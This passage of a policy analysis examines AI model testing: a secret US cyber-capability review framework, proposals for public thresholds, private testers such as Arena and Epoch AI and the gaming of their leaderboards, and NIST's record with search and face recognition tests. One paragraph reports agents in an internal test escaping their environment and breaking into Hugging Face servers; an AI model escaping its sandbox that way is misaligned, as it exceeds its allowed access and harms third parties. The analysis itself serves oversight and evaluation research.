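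Excluding open models is hard to justify on security grounds. An open model that hacks well is at least as dangerous as a closed one, and its developer cannot withdraw it once people have copies, so testing it before release would be more useful. The reason for the exclusion is probably political or commercial, since the administration has wanted to avoid restricting open models.

Even the companies that were briefed had trouble learning the rules. Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported that officials did not let them scan or photograph the final document, so they were working largely from memory. One source said the definition of a covered model amounted to the government telling companies "you know what I mean". Firms that were not briefed knew even less, and Semafor reported industry concern that they might stay out of the process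 as a result.

Protect Democracy requested the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on September 1. It asked only for the rules around the classified benchmarks and thresholds, not for the benchmarks or thresholds themselves. Two weeks later the government released 132 pages, which Marcus (2026) says in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* revealed the framework "very partly". On October 30 the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release anything more. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), the office withheld 30 records totalling 60 pages, including a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31, and 28 messages to AI companies about which trusted partners could have early access.

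The government withheld the framework partly under the national security exemption, which applies only to properly classified information. That is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August that the framework was unclassified. The government also relied on exemptions for internal deliberations and for information protected by a cybersecurity law, so it could still win the case without the national security exemption.

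As of early November, the public had no official text of the framework, no definition of a covered model, no list of trusted partners or rules for choosing them, and no statement of the program's legal basis. Conner (2026) adds in *The Many Open Questions* that nobody outside the process knew whether the framework stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

### The case against a secret threshold

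Critics object first that a developer cannot contest a decision it doesn't understand. Even a test run honestly will misclassify some models near the threshold. On the test with 50 tasks and a threshold of 25, a model that can solve 45% of all tasks of that kind should fall below the threshold, but it has about a 28% chance of solving 25 or more through luck in the choice of tasks. With 200 tasks and a threshold of 100, the chance would be about 9%. A developer that knew the number of tasks and its model's score could tell whether the result was close and ask for a longer test, but it can't do this if it is told only that its model is covered.

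If the NSA wrongly designates a model, its developer will complain. Missing a dangerous model is worse for the public and much harder to notice, because the developer has no reason to object and outsiders who might have found the error have never seen the test. Outsiders also cannot tell whether the evaluators are capable or their assumptions sound, as Londoño (2026) argues in *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*. A passing result therefore gives no real reassurance to the people most worried about AI.

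Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress imagines the administration giving one party's national committee early access to a new model before an election and denying it to the other party's. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened. But Protect Democracy argues that Congress and the courts could not check for it, because they cannot review rules and decisions they have not seen.

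These criticisms show that someone outside the NSA needs to check its work, but not that everyone must be able to. Members of Congress already oversee secret programs, and people with security clearances can inspect a classified test. The Federation of American Scientists proposes using federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centers have secure facilities and cleared staff, and they don't depend on AI companies for money. But they do depend on the government, and the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose them. They could probably catch technical errors but would be less likely to expose a decision their sponsor had made for political reasons.

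### A public threshold with secret methods

In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) proposes a compromise modelled on export controls. For decades the government published the technical limits above which its controls applied, such as the length of an encryption key or the performance of a computer, but kept its assessment methods classified. De Mooy wants the government to publish the capabilities that trigger review of an AI model, but keep secret the tests it uses to find out what a model can do. A developer should be able to predict before training ends whether the government will want to review its model.

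The comparison is imperfect because hacking ability has no measure like the length of an encryption key, which an engineer can read off the design and check against a published limit. If the published threshold were "solves half the tasks on the NSA's test", a company that had never seen the tasks would learn almost nothing from it. If the threshold were a description, such as "can find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems without human help", the company would know what the government was worried about but not how many successes would meet it.

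The computing power used in training is the closest equivalent, since a developer can calculate it in advance. De Mooy treats it as a screen for deciding which models to examine. But a developer can structure its computing to stay below the threshold, more efficient methods can produce the same abilities with less computing power, and further training that uses little computing power can add dangerous skills to a finished model.

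A workable version would have two stages. A broad public screen would assess models by computing power and scores on public hacking benchmarks, and any model above the threshold would go to the NSA for the secret test. Developers could then predict whether their model would be reviewed, but not the result. They could also game the screen, so the threshold should be low enough that a model just below it is very unlikely to be dangerous. As a result, some harmless models would be delayed unnecessarily by up to 30 days.

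Publishing the screen would reveal little of use to attackers. Knowing that the NSA tests for attacks on operating systems does not help anyone carry one out, and developers already disclose similar judgments about their own models. OpenAI, for example, has said publicly that its Astra model reached the company's highest threshold for cybersecurity risk. Londoño accepts that details useful to attackers should stay classified but sees no justification for hiding the definition of a covered model or the criteria for judging it.

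The rest of De Mooy's proposal would be even easier to publish because none of it reveals how to attack anything. Reviews would have a time limit, with release as the default when time runs out. Each decision would come with a written explanation and could be appealed to another part of the government. Each year the public would learn how many models were reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. These measures would make the process more predictable and limit arbitrary delay, but they would not show that the secret test measures hacking ability well, which only people who can see the test can judge.

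### Which benchmarks the security argument covers

The argument for secrecy is strongest when the test contains unfixed software flaws, little-known steps toward building a weapon, or intelligence about how a foreign government attacks. It gets weaker as that information spreads. Once a software company has fixed a flaw and most of its customers have installed the update, a test that uses the flaw is no more dangerous than the public notice about it. The tester may still want to hide the questions to prevent contamination, but that doesn't require classification, and the tester could release them when it retires the test.

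Order 14409's classified benchmark measures only "advanced cyber capabilities". It leaves out biological and chemical weapons, where secrecy is often just as reasonable, and it doesn't test whether a model stays within its instructions. In July 2026, OpenAI models in an internal test escaped their test environment and broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A test of hacking skill would show that a model could do this, but not whether it would do so without being asked.

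The aftermath of that attack also suggests how much can safely be made public. Protect Democracy notes that within about six weeks, OpenAI had published a 37-page report on it, and two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, had published their own analysis of about 1,300 agent transcripts. The two groups described how some 700 agents took part. If investigators can publish that much about a real attack, the government can probably publish more than it has about how it tests for such attacks.

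Security concerns give almost no reason to keep tests of general performance secret or to have security agencies run them. A test of whether a model can summarize a contract or process an insurance claim contains nothing that would help an attacker. The NSA has no special knowledge of either task, and buyers need to see the scores. The same is true of most mathematics and programming tests. Exceptions include breaking encryption now in use and finding flaws in live software, but a tester could classify those tasks and publish the rest.

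The order does not require secrecy for any of these ordinary tests. But within days of its signing, administration officials told the NIST center to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies implemented it, according to Gizmodo.

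## The case for many independent testers

If a country relies on one official tester, buyers and researchers lose public results whenever the government tells that tester to stop publishing. The June 2026 pause did not bind anyone outside the government. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the research nonprofit Epoch AI released a corrected version of its mathematics benchmark (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*).

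People who favour many independent testers think that no single body should control how foundation models are measured. NIST could still run its own tests, as long as nobody had to treat its scores as definitive.

### What several testers can do that one cannot

Several testers can catch each other's errors. Suppose each tester wrongly passes a dangerous model one time in ten. If three testers make such mistakes independently, all three will pass the model only one time in a thousand. But if they use the same faulty questions, they will make the same mistakes, and the chance that all three pass it stays at one in ten. The number of testers therefore matters less than how much their tests differ.

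A private tester can also fix a bad measure quickly. Arena, a company that ranks models by its users' votes, scores how reliably AI agents use a computer's command line. Its scoring rules sometimes counted correct tests and empty searches as failures. In October 2026, Arena replaced them with an AI judge that looks at what each command was for, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. But scores from before and after such a change don't measure quite the same thing.

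Many testers should also be harder to capture than one. A company would have to win over more people to skew five separate benchmarks than to skew one official benchmark, which takes more work and raises the chance that someone will reveal the attempt. This protection is weaker if the five testers get their funding or model access from the same few companies.

When several testers score the same model, a company can quote only its best result and look better than it is, even if every tester is honest. A single official test avoids this problem. Suppose five testers measure the same skill, each with a standard error of 3 points. The highest of the five scores will be about 3.5 points above the model's true level on average.

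### Would an official test fix one idea of "good" or "safe"?

Suppose a parent asks a model how much of a common painkiller a small child can take. One test might count a refusal as safe because a wrong dose could do harm, while another might count it as unsafe because a parent who gets no answer may guess. If the government adopted the first test, every developer that wanted a good official score would have a reason to train its model to refuse.

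Branford and Kraft (2026) argue in *The Benchmark Trap* that a prominent benchmark turns a limited technical result into public evidence of "reasoning" or "safety", and that developers then build whatever the benchmark rewards. Kraft and two colleagues had earlier analysed 20 question-answering benchmarks and found that several had too many questions about men and Western places. Paying for data about the rest of the world doesn't raise a developer's score on such a test, so the benchmark's bias passes into the models.

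Many benchmarks also lack construct validity, meaning evidence that a test measures what its name suggests. Branford and Kraft cite Bean and colleagues' (2025) review of 445 language model benchmarks. More than half used a contested definition of what they measured or gave none, and nearly half came with no argument or evidence that they measured it. If the government made one of these tests official, the test's definition would become much harder to challenge.

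The paper supports pluralism less than it first appears to. It does not examine an official American benchmark, and most of its evidence comes from a field where anyone can publish a test. That field still settled on a few standards, mostly from well-funded institutions. For example, many researchers use Google's Perspective API to measure how hateful a model's output is, despite the tool's known biases. Google plans to shut it down, so all the testers that rely on it will need a replacement at the same time.

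An official test would probably make this worse in one respect, because a company can ignore an unpopular leaderboard but not a test that a law or federal contract requires. But Congress can make a public agency hold hearings and answer objections, which it can't easily do with a private ranking.

Branford and Kraft differ from both in proposing repeated, local evaluations for particular uses, with regulators providing places where the people affected can challenge the results. They do not explain how a hospital would compare two models using hundreds of local tests. They also go too far in treating claims of human-like reasoning as mainly a profitable myth. Adamczewski and Bloom note in *FrontierMath Erdős* that AI has recently resolved several open problems in mathematics, and a flawed benchmark cannot explain those results.

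### Who pays the testers, and what they get to see

Stanford University's HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) is the best-known university project. Since 2022 it has run models from many developers on the same tasks under the same settings. It reports accuracy alongside measures such as robustness, bias and toxicity, and it publishes the prompts and the models' answers so that others can check the scoring. Research funding pays for it, and it uses most commercial models through the same paid API as any customer. It can therefore compare released products well, but it usually tests them only after their public release and with their safeguards on.

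MLCommons is a consortium of companies and universities that relies on its members for money and engineers. It became known for tests of how fast computer chips run AI, and its AILuminate benchmark now measures how often chatbots give harmful answers. It publishes some prompts for practice and hides others for the official test. Member companies that compete with each other have good reason to stop the consortium from favouring one of them, but much less reason to object to a test that is easy on all of them.

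METR, a nonprofit that tests how well AI agents carry out long tasks and whether they could become dangerous, is funded by donations. It takes no payment from developers for its evaluations but accepts free access and computing credits. It sometimes gets much more access than a customer would, such as the agent transcripts it analysed after the attack on Hugging Face. Such access can come with conditions. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had required approval of the report before publication.

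Arena began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. Anyone can type in a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In September 2025 the company began selling detailed analyses of these votes to developers and other businesses. In January 2026 the company, then called LMArena, announced that it had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion (LMArena, 2026). Its customers included OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft, according to Roof and Drew's *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*. By June its annualized revenue had reached $100 million, according to The Next Web (2026). A later funding round valued it at $3.1 billion, according to UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*.

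Arena's public ranking is free to use, but companies that appear in it pay Arena for other work. Arena would therefore lose money if a large developer took offence and left. Critics fear the same pressure at an industry-funded regulator. The payments don't show that Arena has changed a score for a customer.

None of these testers can require a developer to hand over a model. Like the NIST center, they depend on what developers choose to release or share, and these are often the same developers. OpenAI, for example, is a customer of Arena, gives METR access and paid for Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark.

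### The auditors promised under the White House accord

Another group of outside testers should appear at the end of 2026. On September 29, Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which sets out four layers of control. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company should monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls. A committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed.

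At a later meeting with administration officials, the companies agreed to hire the external auditors by December 31 and have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by January 31, 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

The accord is not legally binding and carries no penalties. It neither names the auditors nor sets technical standards for what they must test, according to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*. According to Kumari's *US AI accord*, the government has not appointed a common auditor, and there is no single testing method. The companies will instead meet regularly to develop standards themselves.

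These auditors will do a different job from a benchmark. An auditor might find that a company's system for detecting dangerous behaviour works as designed, but a buyer still wouldn't know whether the company's model is safer than a rival's. Two auditors using different methods could also approve systems of very different quality. The audits could still catch failures that no benchmark would, such as a monitoring system that staff had switched off. But each company will choose its own auditor, and an auditor that wants to keep the contract has a reason to avoid a damaging report.

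### Private testing on Arena

The main objection to relying on private testers is that companies can game their tests, and the best evidence comes from Arena. Arena turns votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates skill from paired contests. If one model's score is d points above another's, its expected share of the votes between them is 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), ignoring ties. A model with a 50-point lead is therefore expected to win about 57% of the votes, and one with a 100-point lead about 64%.

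In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about two million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 developers, between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that Arena let developers privately test several anonymous versions of a model and publish only the one they chose. To identify these developers, they collected about 5,800 contests in early 2025 and used clues such as the anonymous models' answers about their own identity. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release and ten from Google. Another 16 Meta variants on Arena's separate ranking for image tasks brought Meta's total to 43. They found no private variants from academic laboratories.

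Picking the best of many variants raises the published score even if all the variants are equally good. If 27 identical models each get a score with a standard error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points above the models' true level on average. This bias grows slowly with the number of variants and shrinks as each one collects more votes.

Singh and colleagues estimated the effect with a simulation, but the paper gives two different sizes, about 50 points from testing 20 variants and about 100 points from testing ten. They also ran a small experiment on Arena, in which two identical copies of one model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

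Arena replied that the simulated gain depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the variants differed. Its own simulation, based on real Arena data, produced a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes each. Arena said this gain would fall toward zero as new votes came in. It also said the scores of the two identical copies were within each other's margin of error. Arena denied favouring large companies, saying any developer could test as many variants as Arena's system had room for.

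Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, says the simulation did not separate variants that come first by luck from variants that voters really prefer. Arena considers it part of a benchmark's job to help developers find the best version.

Arena is probably right about luck. The two figures in the paper imply standard deviations among the variants of roughly 27 and 65 points, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the assumed spread. Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked at Cohere, whose models Arena ranks, and they disclosed this. The experiment with identical copies shows that scores are noisy, but it doesn't establish a large bias.

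Arena's answer about real differences is less convincing. A developer that tries 27 versions will find the one that Arena's voters like best, which may not be the best for other uses. For example, Arena said in a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025) that Meta should have made clearer that its Llama 4 entry was customized to appeal to human voters. Branford and Kraft report that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit", with different models used for different benchmarks.

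Willison was disappointed that Arena's first replies didn't address developers picking their best score and hiding the rest. Hidden scores matter even if the published one is accurate, because readers would judge a company differently if they knew that 26 other attempts had scored lower.

Private testing also gives developers data. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared about 30%. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard uses only 500 fixed questions and an AI judge instead of human voters. The experiment therefore supports the narrower claim that a developer can train for this style of test without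 improving much elsewhere.

Arena has since changed some of its rules. It now publishes a log of changes to its methods and a list of retired models. A company that wants a score at launch must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release. If a developer tested a model privately before release, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive, according to its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

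The new votes deal with luck, which was the smaller problem. Developers may still test several variants, see the results privately and withdraw the ones they don't want. Arena still shares conversations from private tests with developers to help them improve their models. It has adopted neither of Singh and colleagues' proposals, which were to publish every variant's score permanently and to set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time.

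### The dispute over FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI announced in November 2024. Mathematicians wrote the problems, and Epoch AI kept nearly all of them unpublished. In December OpenAI announced an impressive score for its o3 model. Epoch AI did not disclose until around then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

OpenAI had also commissioned 300 of the problems and owned them, as Epoch AI later explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had the questions and solutions for all but 50, for which it would receive only the questions. Epoch AI could test any company's model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It had also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, and many of the mathematicians had not known who was paying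 for their work.

Epoch AI's accounts of the secrecy differ slightly. In a comment on the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, one of Epoch AI's leaders wrote that the contract had prevented it from disclosing its funder and OpenAI's access to the data. Epoch AI's later statement said it had always been free to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the project. Both accounts can be true if Epoch AI could mention a sponsor without naming it.

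Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. According to Branford and Kraft, the two sides had only a verbal agreement that it would not. Even without training on the problems, a developer with the answers could have tested several versions of a model on them and released the best one, much as Meta could on Arena. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, believed OpenAI's score was accurate but said Epoch AI could not vouch for it until it had tested o3 itself on the held-out problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

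Epoch AI now discloses on the results page that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. Errors in the problems took longer to come to light. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. The version released in June corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12. Many of the problems had therefore been faulty for about a year and a half, and secrecy made this hard for outsiders to notice. Epoch AI deserves credit for finding and publishing the errors, but the case is poor evidence that competing testers will catch such errors.

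A newer benchmark, by Adamczewski and Bloom, avoids the dispute over access by using 68 conjectures of the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. A sponsor can't have an answer key, because there isn't one. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, so nobody has to trust a human grader. Each model gets the same budget of $300 per problem, and GPT-6 Astra scored 3%. This design suits mathematics, but it would not work for legal advice.

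### Could a public body set rules for testers instead?

A public body could leave the tests to others and set rules for any tester whose results the government relies on. The two disputes suggest that developers should have to register each version of a model before a test begins, and that testers should have to publish every score. Before publishing any results, testers should also have to disclose who paid for the benchmark, who owns its questions and who has seen the answers.

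These rules would leave testers free to disagree about what makes a model good or safe, which addresses much of the worry about an official definition. One tester could count a refusal to discuss a child's medicine as a success and another could count it as a failure, as long as both explained their choice.

Disclosure would not have found the errors in FrontierMath, though. Someone has to check the questions, and a rule-setter that never ran a test would struggle to recognize a bad test. It would need to rerun a sample of tests, which takes some of the same experts, computing power and access to models as testing does. Setting rules might cost less than testing every model, but the government would still have to hire good testers.

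The auditors under the accord would be a sensible place to start, since they still lack a common standard. If the companies write that standard, they will choose the auditors, pay them and decide what they look for. Anthropic has proposed that a public agency rate evaluators and assign them at random. This would remove much of the companies' influence, because an auditor could no longer win work by being lenient. NIST could publish rules for auditors as a voluntary standard without waiting for Congress. A company that disliked the rules could hire an auditor who ignored them, unless its customers, including the federal government, refused to accept the audit.

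## NIST's record in testing machines

NIST has run public tests of other organizations' software for more than 30 years. Its tests of search, face recognition and speaker recognition are evidence of how well it does this and whether the same approach could work for foundation models.

### The shared-task method

NIST follows much the same procedure, known as a shared task, in all three fields. It defines a narrow task, such as deciding whether two photographs show the same person, and announces the scoring rule in advance. Any developer can enter. NIST keeps the answers secret, and sometimes the test data as well. It then scores every entry the same way and publishes a report.

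How much of a test NIST can hide from entrants depends on who runs the software. In its tests of speaker recognition (identifying people by their voices), entrants process the recordings on their own computers and send NIST only the output, according to *The 2021 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation* (2022). This works for a system of any size, but it gives entrants the recordings and requires NIST to trust them not to correct the output by hand. In the face recognition tests, developers send NIST compiled software, and NIST runs it on photographs the developers never see.

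The face tests also have strict publication rules. The 2021 version of NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test* bars anonymous entries and says that NIST will publish all results under the developers' names. A developer can withdraw without a public record only before NIST receives its software. In return, NIST agrees to protect the software as proprietary and use it only for the test. The publication rules prevent the kind of private testing that Arena allowed. A developer can still compare variants on its own photographs, but NIST accepts only one entry per developer every four months.

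NIST has been less strict elsewhere. *The NIST CTS Speaker Recognition Challenge* (2022) describes a test on telephone speech in which teams could submit entries up to three times a day and a leaderboard showed the best results so far. By December 2021, 33 teams had made more than 4,400 submissions in 17 months, an average of about 130 each. The best score from that many attempts may be partly due to luck, as on Arena.

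### The Text Retrieval Conference

In 1990, researchers who built search software had no good way to compare their systems. The largest test collection in common use had about 12,000 documents, and there was no standard way to measure success. Donna Harman, a NIST researcher, was helping DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, build a much larger collection. She suggested releasing it to the public and holding a workshop to compare results. The first Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), in 1992, attracted 28 groups and used about 750,000 documents.

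A TREC test collection consists of documents, a set of queries and a list of the documents relevant to each query. Nobody can read 750,000 documents for every query, so NIST usually pools the top results from all the entrants' systems and has people judge only those. If every system ranks a relevant document low, nobody judges it. Scorers generally count unjudged documents as irrelevant, so a later system with a new approach may get no credit for finding a relevant one.

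Systems score higher when they list relevant documents early. To calculate average precision, a common measure, evaluators take each relevant document in the list and find what fraction of the documents up to and including it are relevant. They then average these fractions. Suppose a query has three relevant documents. A system that lists them first, third and fifth scores (1/1 + 2/3 + 3/5) / 3, or about 0.76, while one that lists them third, fourth and fifth scores (1/3 + 2/4 + 3/5) / 3, or about 0.48.

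Search software improved quickly in TREC's first years. *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program* (Rowe, Wood and colleagues, 2010) cites a study by Buckley, Singhal and Mitra, who tested each year's improvements on the original 1992 collection. Most systems had improved significantly by 1997, and the researchers' own system had gained 20% to 25% a year. The collection stayed the same, so easier questions cannot explain the gains. But the study doesn't show how much of the improvement would have happened without TREC.

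In a study commissioned by NIST, Rowe and colleagues tried to estimate TREC's value. They used contingent valuation, asking researchers to put a dollar value on what they had gained from TREC's collections, methods and workshops, compared with a world in which neither NIST nor any other public agency had supported it. Of the 404 respondents, 93 worked in the United States, including 28 at companies that accounted for 58% of American companies' research spending in the field.

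TREC cost $29 million to run from 1991 to 2009, and its users spent about another $1 million to take part. Survey responses implied benefits of $105 million, or $153 million when Rowe and colleagues extrapolated to organizations that had not responded. After discounting everything to 1991 at 7% a year, they put the costs at $15.9 million and the benefits at $53.3 million to $80.7 million, a return of $3.35 to $5.07 per dollar spent.

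These figures are more precise than the method justifies. Respondents had to estimate benefits from as long as 18 years earlier, and they had reason to overstate the value of a cheap service they wanted to keep. A company or university might also have built a large collection a few years later if NIST had not, which would make TREC's contribution smaller. But the total excludes the benefits to people who use search engines. Even if the true benefit were only a third of the lower estimate, it would still slightly exceed TREC's cost.

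Rowe and colleagues also estimated that, without TREC, Americans would have spent up to 3.15 billion more hours on web searches between 1999 and 2009. This is much weaker evidence, because it depends on researchers' guesses that TREC caused 32% of the improvement in web search.

Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, wrote that TREC had "revitalized research on information retrieval". But he told Rowe and colleagues that it had less influence on web search from the early 2000s, when its collections didn't keep up in size with those search companies were using. TREC continued, and NIST held the 33rd conference in November 2024, according to NIST's *Impact* page. TREC was most useful when researchers had no large collections of their own, and the biggest AI developers today have plenty of data.

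### The face recognition tests

A face recognition algorithm gives a pair of photographs a similarity score and reports a match if the score reaches a threshold. A false positive is a match between photographs of two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two photographs of the same person. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives. Some algorithms compare one photograph with another, for example to unlock a phone, and others search a database for a face.

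In December 2019 NIST published *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), a report on how face recognition errors vary by race, sex and age. NIST tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs were mugshots, visa and immigration application photographs, and pictures of travelers at the border, all from government databases that a private tester would struggle to access.

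Grother and colleagues kept each algorithm's threshold the same for everyone, as most customers do. Many academic studies had instead compared groups' false negative rates at the same false positive rate, which hides any difference in false positives. Those differences turned out to be the larger problem, with false positive rates often differing between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by less than a factor of three.

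In the immigration application photographs, false positives were most common for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and least common for Eastern Europeans. In the mugshots, they were most common for American Indians. Most algorithms made two to five times as many false positives for women as for men, and they also made more for children and the elderly. Several algorithms from China did well on East Asian faces, which suggests that training data matters, though the study did not investigate causes. A few highly accurate algorithms for searching databases had no detectable differences in false positives between demographic groups.

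Critics of face recognition quickly cited the results. In *NIST Study Finds Extensive Bias in Face Surveillance Technology* (2019), the privacy group EPIC repeated its call for a worldwide moratorium on face surveillance. *Federal study confirms racial bias of many facial-recognition systems* (Harwell, 2019) reported that Joy Buolamwini, whose earlier research on bias Amazon had criticized, called the study a "comprehensive rebuttal" to skeptics. Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union said the government should stop using the technology immediately, and that even accurate face recognition would allow surveillance on an unprecedented scale.

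Supporters of the technology used the same data to defend it. *The Critics Were Wrong* (2020), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, focused on the most accurate algorithms. At one threshold, an algorithm produced 13 times as many false positives for American Indian women as for white men, but the rate for American Indian women was still barely more than one in 10,000 comparisons. According to Biometric Update's *Biometrics group comes out swinging after NIST face scan report*, a biometrics trade group conceded that the worst algorithms performed very differently across demographic groups but said nobody would use them.

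ITIF is right that buyers should look at the algorithm they plan to use, and Grother and colleagues gave the same advice. But one of ITIF's main examples, the low error rates of 17 leading algorithms for black women and white men, concerns false negatives, where the gaps were already small. Small false positive rates also add up in a large search. Suppose police search a database for someone who isn't in it, and the database contains a million people of the same sex, age group and origin as that person. If each comparison has a one in 10 million chance of a false match, the search has about a 10% chance of producing at least one. At ten times that rate, the chance is about 63%. These figures assume that the algorithm makes a million separate comparisons, which not all algorithms do.

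The two sides disagreed about what the results meant for policy, but these responses did not challenge NIST's measurements, which is a good sign for a public test. NIST helped by publishing more than 1,200 pages of charts with results for each algorithm, so ITIF could do its own analysis.

NIST's willingness to publish is also evidence of neutrality. Its report on racial bias in face recognition came out during Trump's first term, while the federal government was expanding its use of the technology, and the chairman of the House homeland security committee cited it in asking the administration to reassess those plans. The results also embarrassed companies from more than one country. *U.S. government study finds racial bias in facial recognition tools* (Wolfe and Dastin, 2019) reported that an algorithm from China's SenseTime falsely matched pictures of Somali men more than 10% of the time.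 Yitu, another Chinese company, did well. In some searches, Microsoft's algorithm produced almost ten times as many false positives for women of color as for men of color.

The study had two important gaps. It used no surveillance footage or pictures from the internet, and the website Privacy SOS argued that the disparities would be worse in the low-quality images that police often have. Amazon, which sold its Rekognition software to police, did not take part, saying that nobody could test Rekognition properly outside Amazon's cloud service. Patrick Grother, who led the study, replied that Microsoft and others with cloud-based systems had managed to submit software. NIST couldn't compel Amazon to enter, so police forces that used Rekognition had no NIST result for it.

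The tests continue under the name Face Recognition Technology Evaluation. NIST published results for 21 developers in September 2026, and its October and November reports listed another 38 entries, according to Biometric Update's *NIST FRTE 1:1 face verification results reveal wide accuracy gaps across applications*. The mugshot test is close to saturation, with four developers tied for the lead at a false negative rate of 0.20% and 12 more at 0.21%.

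Progress on demographic differences is harder to see. Biometric Update's *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (2026) reports that people from West Africa were the worst-affected regional group for 97.3% of the algorithms analyzed, and that women fared worse than men for 98.8%. These figures show that the pattern has persisted but not whether the gaps have shrunk. In 2019, Grother and colleagues suggested a reason for slow progress, writing that developers entered mainly to reduce their overall false negative rate. NIST has since published each algorithm's best and worst false positive rates across groups in *FRTE Demographics*, but a developer can still do well on the main accuracy tables despite large differences between groups.

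NIST has also made its database search test harder to enter. It closed the test on October 30, 2026, and planned to reopen it a month later with more varied photographs. New entrants must first show that their algorithms can match pairs of photographs accurately. About three in ten of the algorithms with a relevant result would fail this requirement, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation* (2026). The rule saves NIST from running weak software on large databases, but it makes the test somewhat less open to newcomers.

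### Speaker recognition and the effect of repeated tests

NIST began regular speaker recognition tests in 1996 and has made them harder as the technology improved, according to *Two decades into speaker recognition evaluation*. This keeps the tests from becoming saturated but makes progress difficult to measure. If the error rate stays at 5% while the recordings get noisier, the systems have improved. Martin and Przybocki, who worked at NIST, recognized this problem early. In *The NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluations*, they considered how far they could measure progress between 1996 and 2001, and described the improvements in the latest round as "apparent".

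Researchers at Brno University of Technology, who had entered NIST's speaker recognition tests since 2006, tested five methods from different periods on eight sets of recordings (Matějka, Plchot and colleagues, 2019, *13 years of speaker recognition research at BUT*). For each set, they trained the methods only on data available in that year. They concluded that NIST's tests had become harder and that better methods had emerged in response. The newest method would have worked well even with the training data available in 2006, so the improvement didn't just come from having more data.

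This is good evidence that the methods improved, but weaker evidence that NIST's tests caused the improvement. Matějka and colleagues had no comparison without the tests, and they wrote the paper partly to thank NIST. Their history does show that a test can spread a good method, but also that its rankings can lead researchers to overlook one. A technique for correcting differences between telephones and microphones performed well in 2004 but went largely unnoticed because it wasn't part of a top-scoring system. Other groups quickly adopted it after it did very well in 2006.

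Changing the test also exposed a weakness that a fixed test might have missed. By 2016 the Brno group was getting excellent results from a method that used a neural network trained to distinguish speech sounds. The method did badly on NIST's test that year, which used different languages from the development data. The group thought the change of language was the most likely reason.

NIST collected handwritten digits for training and testing recognition software, but the two sets differed by accident. The training digits came from Census Bureau employees and the test digits from high school students, whose writing was harder to read. A poor score could therefore reflect the change of writers as much as the quality of the software. Because the data were public, outside researchers were able to fix the test. They mixed the two groups to make MNIST, with 60,000 images for training and 10,000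 for testing.

### How much carries over to foundation models

Foundation models have many more uses than the software in these tests. Even face recognition results depend heavily on the setting. In September 2026 the leading algorithms missed about 0.1% of matches between visa photographs, but most missed almost 4% when one of the pictures came from a kiosk. Aksënova, van Esch and colleagues (2021) noted in *How Might We Create Better Benchmarks for Speech Recognition?* that speech recognition systems with impressive benchmark scores can struggle in other uses. A foundation model's score on one task is likely to be an even poorer guide to its performance on others.

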